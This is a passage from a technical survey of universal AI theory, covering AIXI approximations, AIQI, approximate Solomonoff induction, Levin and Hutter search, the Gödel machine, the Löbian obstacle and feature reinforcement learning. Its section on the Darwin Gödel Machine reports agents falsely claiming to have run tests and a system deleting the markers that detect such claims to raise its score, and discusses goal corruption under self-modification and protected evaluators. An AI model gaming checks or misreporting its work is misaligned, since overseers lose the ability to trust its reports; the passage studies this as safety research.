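Veness and colleagues let the agent learn while it explored at random, then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. The tasks use different reward scales, so their scores are not comparable.

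| Task | Steps of experience | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rewarding cell in a four-cell corridor, with useless observations | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Find cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Listen for a tiger, then choose the other door | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| Reach the corner of a 4 × 4 grid, with useless observations | 25,000 | 0.24 |
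| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

These results were close to optimal. In Kuhn poker, for example, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two other algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could run them.

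A simpler planner did almost as well on most of the tasks, which suggests that these tasks mainly tested the learned model. The exception was the harder tiger task, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

Pacman was a much larger problem, with about 10^60 states. The agent could see only nearby walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, and whether food was close by. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its trees used at most 96 bits of history and each step took 26 bits, so the agent could use fewer than four full steps of its past.

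That is much narrower than the class of all computable environments. The theoretical argument that the agent is optimal in the long run also covers only environments that depend on a limited stretch of recent history, follow fixed rules and let the agent recover from mistakes. Veness and colleagues admit that this argument is not completely rigorous.

### Agents that predict themselves

Planning takes a lot of computation because an agent has to consider every sequence of actions it might take. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of environments, but it also has a mixture of policies that might describe its own behaviour. For each possible next action, it estimates how much reward it would receive if it then continued as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

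A chess player does something similar when she judges a move by how well she usually plays from such positions. Move A might be worth 0.9 with perfect play, but if she expects to score only 0.3 after A and 0.5 after B, she chooses B. If her play after A improves, her estimate for A will rise and she may switch to A.

It is harder to prove that this process leads to optimal behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* repeats a criticism by Wyeth that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It repairs the result by making the agent act at random with a small, constant probability. The modified agent eventually comes within a small margin of the optimum if its mixtures include the true environment and its own policy.

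The same paper, from February 2026, introduces AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment either. Much of practical reinforcement learning is "model-free" in this sense, but AIQI is the first model-free agent proven to become nearly optimal in general environments.

For each action, AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M values. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

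The agent learns the true return of an action only H steps later, so its most recent returns are always missing. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each predictor records a return only at every Nth step. By the time a predictor makes its next forecast, the agent knows all the earlier returns on that predictor's record.

The theorem is that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value with probability one. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the stated conditions require:

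- a return that covers 917 steps
- at least 10,000 possible values for the return
- about 1,300 predictors
- a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average.

Each predictor therefore gets a new example only once in about 1,300 steps, and the theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. AIQI also never stops taking random actions. If it had two actions and τ were 1/10,000, it would press the red button that destroys it within 20,000 steps on average.

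The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's hypotheses must include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on the predictors. AIQI therefore needs a correct hypothesis about the results of its own behaviour, whereas AIXI needs one only about its environment. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it, makes this possible.

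Neither agent can be computable if its guarantee covers all computable environments. For any computable policy, the environment that rewards the action the policy is less likely to take keeps it at least 0.49 below the optimum, while the theorems guarantee a much smaller gap. A computer can run agents of this type if they use a narrower class of hypotheses, and the AIQI paper includes experiments with a computable approximation.

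AIQI can also choose poor actions if it learns from a record of someone else's behaviour. Suppose a beginner often plays a strong chess opening and then loses. In the record, low returns follow the opening, so AIQI may avoid it. The paper proves that AIQI can remain well below the optimum in such cases, even when AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same record.

### Close to universal on average

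Some researchers describe large neural networks as approximations of a Bayesian mixture. If each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn source, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture of all the sources, each weighted by its probability of being drawn. Approximating this mixture could explain how a language model adapts to a new task from a few examples. If the sources are random programs, the mixture approaches Solomonoff's predictor, and researchers have trained networks on such data.

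Real training never reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what remains of the guarantees when a predictor's total log loss, averaged over the mixture, is at most η bits above the minimum. For a source with weight w, they prove that

Σ (error)² ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

where the constant is rounded. The first term is the usual price of learning which source is the true one. The second arises because the source contributes only a share w to the average. A mistake that costs 1,000 bits on a source with a weight of one in a million adds only 0.001 bits to the average loss. Under the universal prior, w is about 2^(−K) for a source of complexity K, so the bound grows like K + η × 2^K.

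Li and Teng also prove that the exponential term is unavoidable. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the first part of that sequence a probability of 2^(−30). If the predictor is changed to give even odds on each of the next million bits after this beginning, its loss rises by at most one bit per symbol, and only when the beginning occurs. Its expected total loss under the mixture therefore rises by less than 0.001 bits. This source always produces the beginning, however, so the predictor's total squared error on it is about 500,000. If the source's weight is also about 2^(−30), the exact mixture's total would be at most about 21. For the universal prior, infinitely many sources allow a construction like this.

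The error bounds are much better on average. If the test sources come from the same distribution as the training sources, the total extra error is at most about η. If some sources are up to C times as common in the test as in training, the bound on the total error grows in proportion to log C + Cη.

Li and Teng see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a task makes up one in a million training sequences. Ignoring the constant, the bound allows an extra error of 10,000 on that task. If the task made up one in a hundred sequences and training still reached the same η, the bound would allow an extra error of only 1.

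The lower bound proves that some predictors have a very low average loss but perform terribly on a rare source. It does not show that training tends to produce such predictors. A network may handle rare sources well because it uses the same internal methods for them as for common ones. But a low average loss is not evidence that it handles rare sources well, so anyone who relies on a network for an unusual task should test it on that task.

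Putnam's argument sets a stricter limit, because it shows that no computable predictor can stay within a finite η of the universal mixture forever. If one did, the upper bound would make its total error finite on every computable sequence, but Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which its total error is infinite. η must therefore grow without limit for every computable predictor as the sequences get longer, so a trained network can be close to Solomonoff's predictor only on sequences of limited length.

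### Measuring intelligence

Items 7a to 7c on Hutter's 2009 list concern a measure of intelligence based on AIXI. Legg surveys definitions and tests of intelligence for humans, animals and machines, and draws from them an informal definition: roughly, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The formal version, which he developed with Hutter, is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

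The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward is at most 1, and V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. Suppose the sum included only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 12 bits. The simpler one would have four times the weight of the other. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other would total 3.7 in units of 2^(−12), and one that scored 0.5 and 1 would total 3.

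Legg also compares this measure with earlier formal definitions and tests, which partly answers item 7a. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior, so the measure depends on the reference machine as much as AIXI does. If the reference machine had a dogmatic prior, an agent that followed the policy favoured by that prior would get nearly the highest score, even if the policy were to do nothing.

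The formula also contains an infinite sum and the incomputable K, so item 7b is the problem of finding a version that a computer can run. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness developed a prototype that estimates the measure by sampling environments, and used it to evaluate several artificial agents. The prototype replaces the sum with an average over randomly generated programs, which makes possible the kind of experiments proposed in item 7c.

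Chance variation is manageable in such a test, since with scores between 0 and 1 and 10,000 independently sampled environments, the standard error of the average is at most 0.005. Coverage is a harder problem, because a particular 30-bit program turns up only about once in a billion samples. The score therefore depends almost entirely on very simple environments. As with Li and Teng's predictors, a good average would be little evidence of how an agent behaves in a rare environment that matters. The tester also has to choose a programming language and decide how long to wait for a program that may never respond.

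More recently, Genewein and colleagues have used universal AI as a theoretical reference point, placing it at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss how fast AI systems are improving in terms of computing power, scaling laws and methods that combine results from many benchmarks.

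## Hutter search and the Gödel machine

No computable agent is optimal in every environment, but a program might still solve each well-defined problem about as fast as any other program can, or keep rewriting itself into a provably better one. In the early 2000s, Hutter designed a program to do the first, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, his colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, designed one to do the second. Both programs search for mathematical proofs and build on a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

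### Levin search

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and stops when one of them prints an answer that passes the check. Levin recalls that he was excited by Kolmogorov's work on complexity and noticed that a similar construction gives a nearly optimal algorithm for any search problem.

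A 20-bit program gets about one in every million steps. If it needs 1,000 steps to find and check the answer, the search takes about 10^9 steps. A computer that runs one program at a time can work in phases, giving each program of l bits 2^(i−l) steps in phase i. The 20-bit program then gets 1,024 steps in phase 30 and finishes. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the 30 phases together take at most about 2 × 10^9 steps.

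The search is thus one or two million times slower than the 20-bit program, and this factor is the same for inputs of any size. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin search is optimal, but for a 100-bit program the factor is about 10^30.

A designer can reduce the factor by giving promising programs a larger share of the time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a version for solving a series of problems. It spends half its time on programs that extend the most recent successful one. In Schmidhuber's experiments, it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves.

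*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) applies the same idea to puzzles, with sequences of moves in place of programs. A policy assigns each sequence a probability, and the bound on the search time depends on the probability of a sequence that reaches the goal. If the policy gives each of 20 correct moves a probability of 1/2, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million. At 0.9 per move, it is about one in eight. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) adds a component that estimates where best to restart the search. At 1/2 per move, restarting halfway replaces one search for a one-in-a-million sequence with two searches for one-in-a-thousand sequences.

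### A fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

Many problems have no quick way to check an answer. Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices, for which he knew of no check much faster than the calculation itself. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), he replaces the check on each answer with a proof that the program is always right.

The user supplies a program p* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly. Given an input x, Hutter search runs three processes at once:

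1. Process A gets 10% of the computing time and lists all the proofs in a formal system. Some proofs end with the statement that a program p gives the same output as p* on every input and takes at most t(x) steps. Whenever A finds one, it adds p and t to a list.
2. Process B gets another 10% and calculates the time bounds t(x) on the list for the actual input. It works on all of them in parallel, with more time for shorter entries, and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
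3. Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is now best and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. When a run finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

For any program p that has a proof of this kind, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because C keeps restarting with runs of doubled length, it may take up to 4t(x) steps to complete a run that is long enough, and it has only 80% of the time.

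Hutter could reduce the factor to just over 4 by giving C a larger share of the computing time, but no further. Later descriptions, including Hutter's 2009 list, give 1 + ε for any ε above zero. To achieve this, C can stop restarting at fixed intervals and switch programs only when the new program's time bound is lower than what remains of the current program's bound. Once B has calculated t(x), the remaining bound is at most t(x) and falls with every step C takes. The factor is therefore close to 1 if C gets nearly all the computing time. A and B then get less time, so c and d grow in proportion to 1/ε.

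The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Suppose some program needs only 10n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists. For large enough n, Hutter search with the original schedule would take little more than 50n² log n steps, even if nobody ever discovered the program or the proof.

The difficulty is how large the input must be. Process A goes through proofs in order of length, and the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit. For a proof of L bits, Hutter estimates c at about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², up to a constant factor. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, which is very short for a formal proof, c would be about 10^309. Hutter search would not overtake the standard method until the matrices had about 10^103 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

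Hutter points out that if process A saves its progress, a long series of inputs incurs the extra running time c only once. That doesn't help when c is too long to be feasible even once. He also suggests replacing the list of all proofs with a good theorem prover, which might find the right proof far sooner, though there is no general guarantee of how much sooner.

The result is still surprising, because Manuel Blum had proved in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on almost all inputs. Hutter search does not contradict this, because its speed is guaranteed only relative to programs that have proofs of correctness and of a time bound. Among these programs, extra length adds very little speed. Hutter search combined with the shortest program provably equivalent to p* is only a constant number of bits longer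 than that program, and it obeys the same kind of time bound.

Hutter search is correct only if its formal system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a program with wrong answers is correct, and process C might then run that program. A proof within the system that Hutter search is correct would therefore prove the system's consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so Hutter search could never add itself to its list of programs proved correct.

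### The Gödel machine

Hutter search lists proofs in the same way forever, so it never gets better at finding them. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine starts with a program for interacting with its environment, which can be any existing learning algorithm or even AIXItl, Hutter's agent of limited size. Alongside it runs a proof searcher that applies Levin search to programs that write proofs. The axioms available to these programs describe

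- how the hardware changes the contents of memory from one step to the next
- the initial software, including the proof searcher
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
- the rewards for inputs and the costs of actions and computing time
- the utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
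- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

Including a description of the software in the software is not circular, since a program can contain instructions that print its own text.

The machine may replace its software only after it has proved a "target theorem" about the replacement:

utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of continuing with the current program

While the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose it has found a rewrite that would earn a total reward of 120. If further searching would soon find a better one, so that waiting would earn 140, the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. If little time is left and waiting would earn only 110, the theorem is true, and the machine makes the change once it has a proof.

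Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The term is stronger than the result, which shows only that making the rewrite is better than waiting for the current proof searcher to find another. A rewrite worth 1,000 may exist, but if the search would not find it in time, the one worth 120 still counts as globally optimal.

The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true. If they wrongly state that a robot's battery never runs out, the machine may validly prove that it should adopt a program that drains the battery.

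Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He replies that people are no better off, because they can't do much without a proof either. This reply is weak, because engineers constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but cannot prove, and most software has improved in this way.

Finding useful proofs would also be hard. Schmidhuber's easiest examples are simple gains, such as doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines when the change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime. For a robot in a city, the axioms would have to describe the city well enough for the proof searcher to compare the results of two whole programs over the robot's lifetime. Nobody has built a full working Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until capable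 language-model agents arrived. The best-known systems that use such agents replace the proofs with tests.

The proof requirement protects the machine's formal goal. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one, so it can't adopt a function that gives large rewards for nothing. But the same rule protects a badly chosen goal equally well. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action as quickly as possible earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

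### The Löbian obstacle

Replacing the proof searcher causes a more basic problem. The new program will make further changes whenever it finds proofs that they are useful, so the current program must first prove that acting on those proofs will have good results.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper on this problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the foundations of AI safety. Agents "tile" if they approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which can do the same in turn. In a simple model, a parent agent considers whether to build a successor, and each may act only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe.

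1. The parent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs the further step "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. The parent doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will consider, so it needs this step for every b.
4. The logician Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S itself. If T proved the step for every b, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including setting off a bomb.

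The parent therefore cannot approve the successor in this way, even if the successor is an exact copy of it. This limitation differs from the Gödel machine's inability to use improvements it cannot prove, because here the parent cannot justify relying on the method it already uses. The parent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions itself, but that would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the parent cannot.

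A parent with a stronger formal system can trust a successor with a weaker one. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. If the designer adds 100 such layers, the agents can build 100 generations of successors, but each generation has a weaker system than the one before, whereas a self-improving agent should become better at reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to let parent and successor share a system, but they regarded the underlying problem as only partly solved and left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide on self-modification.

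Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, showed in 2014 that too much trust causes a different failure. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. At each step it can press the button, or it can leave the task to an identical successor if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. An agent that fully trusts its successor's proofs can argue that the successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, so the button will be pressed in either case and the agent can leave the task. Every successor argues the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

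Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. These agents all have the same goal, unlike the agent with a moving window, which also never presses its button. They fail because each agent's proof relies on the next agent's proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the simple approaches either lead to this failure or stop the agent from approving rewrites that are obviously safe.

### Trust without certainty

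Löb's theorem applies to proofs, so an agent might avoid the obstacle by accepting high probability instead of proof. It would then need sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not provide them, because it gives every logical consequence of the axioms a probability of 1 from the start.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their program treats probabilities as prices in a market. A statement with probability 0.7 costs 70 cents, and the buyer gets a dollar if it is true. The program sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept underpricing a recognizable class of provable statements, for example, a strategy could exploit this by buying them.

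Such a program comes to trust its own reasoning. In the limit, given that its later self will assign a statement a probability above 0.9, the program assigns that statement a probability of at least about 0.9. It also becomes confident that no proof of any length it can calculate derives a contradiction from its axioms. Löb's theorem does not rule out these beliefs because neither amounts to a proof.

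This solves an important part of the problem by showing that a computable reasoner can have well-founded trust in its later beliefs. But the program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. They also concern beliefs about statements, whereas a self-modifying agent has to choose actions. An agent could have accurate beliefs about arithmetic and still misjudge what would happen if it replaced its own software.

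In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) work on the part about actions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but note that he did not prove that such agents would tile. They sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a whole policy, instead of reconsidering after each observation. Its standpoint doesn't shift as it learns, so it has less reason to change its successor's decisions. These results are a starting point for a theory of trust, but are far from a test that an engineer could apply to a rewritten program.

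### Replacing proof with testing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent another tool may confuse the language model that has to use it, even if the tool seems helpful. They therefore measure the result after letting the system change its own code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats the following steps.

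1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

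The agents change their tools and working methods, but not the language model or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. This makes the system less self-referential than Schmidhuber's design.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view and replace selected lines instead of whole files. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues used the same agent to make every change, progress soon slowed. Progress was also worse without the archive, because one bad change made later ones harder.

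The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. The models' training data probably included SWE-bench problems, but that alone can't explain the difference, because both agents used the same model.

The archive allows progress that the Gödel machine's rule would make difficult. At two points in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, and later changes raised it above its previous level. A Gödel machine could have made the changes that lowered the score only if it had already proved that they would lead to a net improvement.

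However, a test score only estimates an agent's ability. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%. Part of the apparent gain on the 50 tasks was therefore probably luck, because a search that keeps the best of many agents favours those that happen to suit those tasks.

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. The Decoder reports an experiment in which the system had to reduce false claims by its agents, such as saying they had run tests when they had not. It developed some real countermeasures, but in some cases it removed the markers used to detect the false claims, which improved the score without fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour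 over generations if a benchmark leaves out safety.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by its descendants. If agent A scores 50% and its descendants 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants 60%, B is the more promising parent. This criterion is closer to the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also accounts for the later changes that a rewrite makes possible. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience.

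One fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is the procedure that makes the modifications. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, another successor, Hyperagents, can edit this procedure, and its performance improved in more than one field. Making the procedure editable restores some of the self-reference in Schmidhuber's design but not the proof requirement meant to make it safe.

These systems gave up the guarantee about the future. The target theorem covers everything the new program will do from then on, to the extent that the axioms are true, whereas a test covers only a sample of tasks. A rewrite that causes a disaster on one task in 10,000 has a 98% chance of getting through 200 random test tasks without any sign of trouble, even if the agent behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards.

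### What preserved goals still require

A more realistic use of proof may be to establish narrow facts. Proving that a new program has no permission to alter its test or its log is much easier than proving that it will earn more reward over its lifetime. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This would have prevented an agent from deleting the markers if they were in the protected part, but it would not prevent an agent from writing false output that the evaluator accepts.

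The evaluator also needs a way to measure whether the agent still has the intended goal. Benchmark scores cannot show this, because an agent that pursues only high scores may do as well on every task as one that has kept the goal. The Gödel machine has a precise utility function to preserve, but its designer still faces the difficulty of writing the intended goal as a formula.

Finally, the checks have to become stricter as the changes accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that at least one of 1,000 rewrites does so is about 63%. If the risk of the nth rewrite is instead at most 0.1% divided by n², the total risk stays below 0.2% however long the process continues. For the thousandth rewrite, that limit is one in a billion. A designer using random testing alone would need about three billion tests without a failure to establish that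 rate with 95% confidence. Self-improvement that continues for many generations therefore needs some assurance other than testing, and neither the Gödel machine nor the current theory of tiling agents yet provides it in a usable form.

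## Learning which parts of the history matter

A chess player needs to see the board to choose a good move but seldom needs to know how the pieces got there. AIXI, by contrast, conditions on everything it has seen since its first step. Its history keeps growing, so no history occurs twice, and the agent cannot learn by counting what usually happened next. Practical methods such as Q-learning depend on repetition, so they work well when the agent keeps returning to a small number of situations, or states.

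In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) tries to let an agent find such states for itself. A feature map Φ assigns each history h one of a finite set of states, s = Φ(h), and the agent treats all histories with the same state alike. With a good map, the states behave like a Markov decision process, where what comes next depends only on the current state and action, so standard methods can find a good policy.

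Different tasks need different maps. In chess against an opponent with a fixed style of play, the agent needs only the current position. For moving objects, it needs two successive snapshots, which together show velocities as well as positions. For a row of slot machines, it needs only a count of past results. Hutter gives the harder example of a robot with a camera. Tiny details of an image are irrelevant when the robot drives a car, but they may distinguish an original painting from a copy. A designer can't know in advance which details will matter, so the agent needs a way to compare maps using its own experience.

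### Putting a price on a map

Hutter compares maps by the number of bits needed to write down the agent's experience in terms of their states. The basic formula is for n independent draws from m possible symbols:

CL = n·H + ((m − 1)/2) log₂ n

H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol in the best code for them. It is 1 for equal numbers of heads and tails, and 0 if only one symbol occurs. The other term is the number of bits needed to state the frequencies. One can estimate a frequency from n draws only to within about 1/√n, so ½ log₂ n bits are enough for each. The last frequency needs no bits because it follows from the others.

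In a Markov decision process, the states that follow a particular state and action are independent draws. Applying the formula to every such pair and adding the results gives the code length of the states. The rewards that follow each combination of state, action and next state are independent draws too, so the same method gives their code length. The full criterion is

Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

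where CL(Φ) is the length of a description of the map itself, which favours the simpler of two maps that otherwise do equally well. The agent looks for the map with the lowest cost.

Suppose an agent with only one possible action watches two lamps for 16 steps. The left lamp alternates between on and off, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when that lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The right lamp goes on and off at random. If we ignore the description of the map, the code lengths in bits are as follows.

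| The map keeps | Number of states | Code for states | Code for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| The left lamp | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both lamps | 4 | 28 | 4 | 32 |

With a single state, the rewards look like 16 coin flips, which take 16 bits plus 2 for the frequency. If the map keeps only the left lamp, each state always leads to the other, so H is 0 and only the frequencies need bits. If it keeps both lamps, there are four states, each with two equally common successors. Each state occurs four times and needs 4 bits for its successors and 3 for their frequencies.

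The right lamp is an example of the irrelevant input in item 5i. Remembering it lengthens the code for the states without shortening the code for the rewards, so a map that ignores it scores better on the criterion.

A criterion that also coded the raw observations could select a different map. Suppose the right lamp followed a complicated but predictable pattern. A map that tracked the pattern would shorten the code for the observations and might be selected, although the pattern has no effect on the rewards. AIXI has to model such patterns. Item 5i in Hutter's list of open problems refers to feature reinforcement learning as a model that deals with irrelevant input explicitly. This reformulates the item, since feature reinforcement learning describes a different agent from AIXI.

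### When the criterion forgets too much

The states are the map's own constructions, and the agent has no interest in them except as a way to predict rewards. Charging the full price for them can therefore make the agent forget something useful. In an example of Hutter's, each observation is a fair coin flip, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the latest one. The correct map remembers two observations. His formulas give these code lengths after 1,000 steps:

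| Observations remembered | Code for states | Code for rewards | Plain total | Total with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 | 1,813 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 | 1,025 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 | 148 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 | 195 |

Under the plain total, the correct map ranks first, but remembering one observation ranks below remembering none. Knowing the latest observation removes about one bit per step from the rewards and adds one bit per step to the states, so the extra frequencies put this map behind. With fewer than 25 steps of experience, even the correct map ranks below the map that remembers nothing.

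In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) give the code for the states a small weight and the code for the rewards a large one. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, shown in the last column, remembering one observation now counts as a clear improvement, which helps a search that reaches good maps by small steps. They also reduce the penalty for stating frequencies, so that the agent can settle on a detailed map with less data.

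Hutter had proposed a more principled correction, which codes only the rewards and sums over all possible sequences of states. He left open whether this was the right criterion.

### Experiments on small tasks

Nguyen and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. Its maps are context trees like those of MC-AIXI-CTW, but each tree turns recent actions and observations into a state. The agent first takes random actions, then searches for a tree with a low cost and runs Q-learning on the resulting states. It can repeat the search as its experience grows.

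The agent was tested on four small domains: a 4 × 4 grid, the tiger problem, the cheese maze and Kuhn poker. It did better than U-tree, an older method that grows a tree by local statistical tests, and active-LZ, which is based on a compression algorithm. It was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, which mixes all the trees instead of picking one, and it used less time and memory. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives an upper bound on the number of nodes MC-AIXI-CTW keeps in memory, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. An agent that has picked one small tree needs only a table for that tree's states.

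Context trees are a poor way to remember something from long ago. If a sign at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the far end, 50 steps later, the tree has to cover all 50 steps. In 2012 Mayank Daswani, Peter Sunehag and Hutter added loops, which let a tree skip any number of uninformative steps. Their agent matched the earlier one on tasks that needed only a short memory. On the corridor task (the T-maze), it outperformed methods based on LSTMs, a type of neural network with a memory.

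In *Q-learning for History-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the same researchers replaced the code lengths with the error in predicting the return, plus a penalty for larger maps. On a partially observable version of Pacman, this agent earned about as much reward as MC-AIXI-CTW while using less than half the computing time and one thirty-sixth of the memory.

These results show that one well-chosen map can replace an enormous mixture on problems of this size. Three difficulties kept the method from progressing much further.

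Searching over maps is the most obvious problem. In 2009, Hutter named better ways to generate and search for maps as a major open problem. With two possible actions and two possible observations, Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives 5 trees of depth two, 677 of depth four and about 2 × 10^45 of depth eight, though a tree of depth eight covers only four actions and four observations. They restrict the search to trees in which the current state and the next action and observation determine the next state, and they use a randomised search that sometimes accepts a worse tree to escape a local optimum.

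Exploration limits what the search can find, because the agent can judge a map only on the experience collected so far. If an important part of the world lies behind a long series of correct choices, random actions will hardly ever reach it. Until the agent gets there, a map that ignores the route scores better. Hutter's original design adds an imaginary state with a very high reward, which seems easier to reach through actions the agent has rarely tried. This encourages exploration within a given map, but it does not ensure that the agent collects the data needed to find a better one.

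The tables also grow too fast. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million states, and the agent has to learn separately what follows each of them. Hutter thought such unstructured states suited only very simple tasks. He planned a second part of the theory, in which the agent would predict each feature from a few others.

### Choosing from a given list of maps

Some of these difficulties disappear if a designer supplies the candidate maps. Sunehag and Hutter proved in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (2010) that, under suitable conditions, a criterion of this type eventually chooses only among maps that are optimal by its own standard. The paper mostly concerns prediction and only briefly discusses agents that act.

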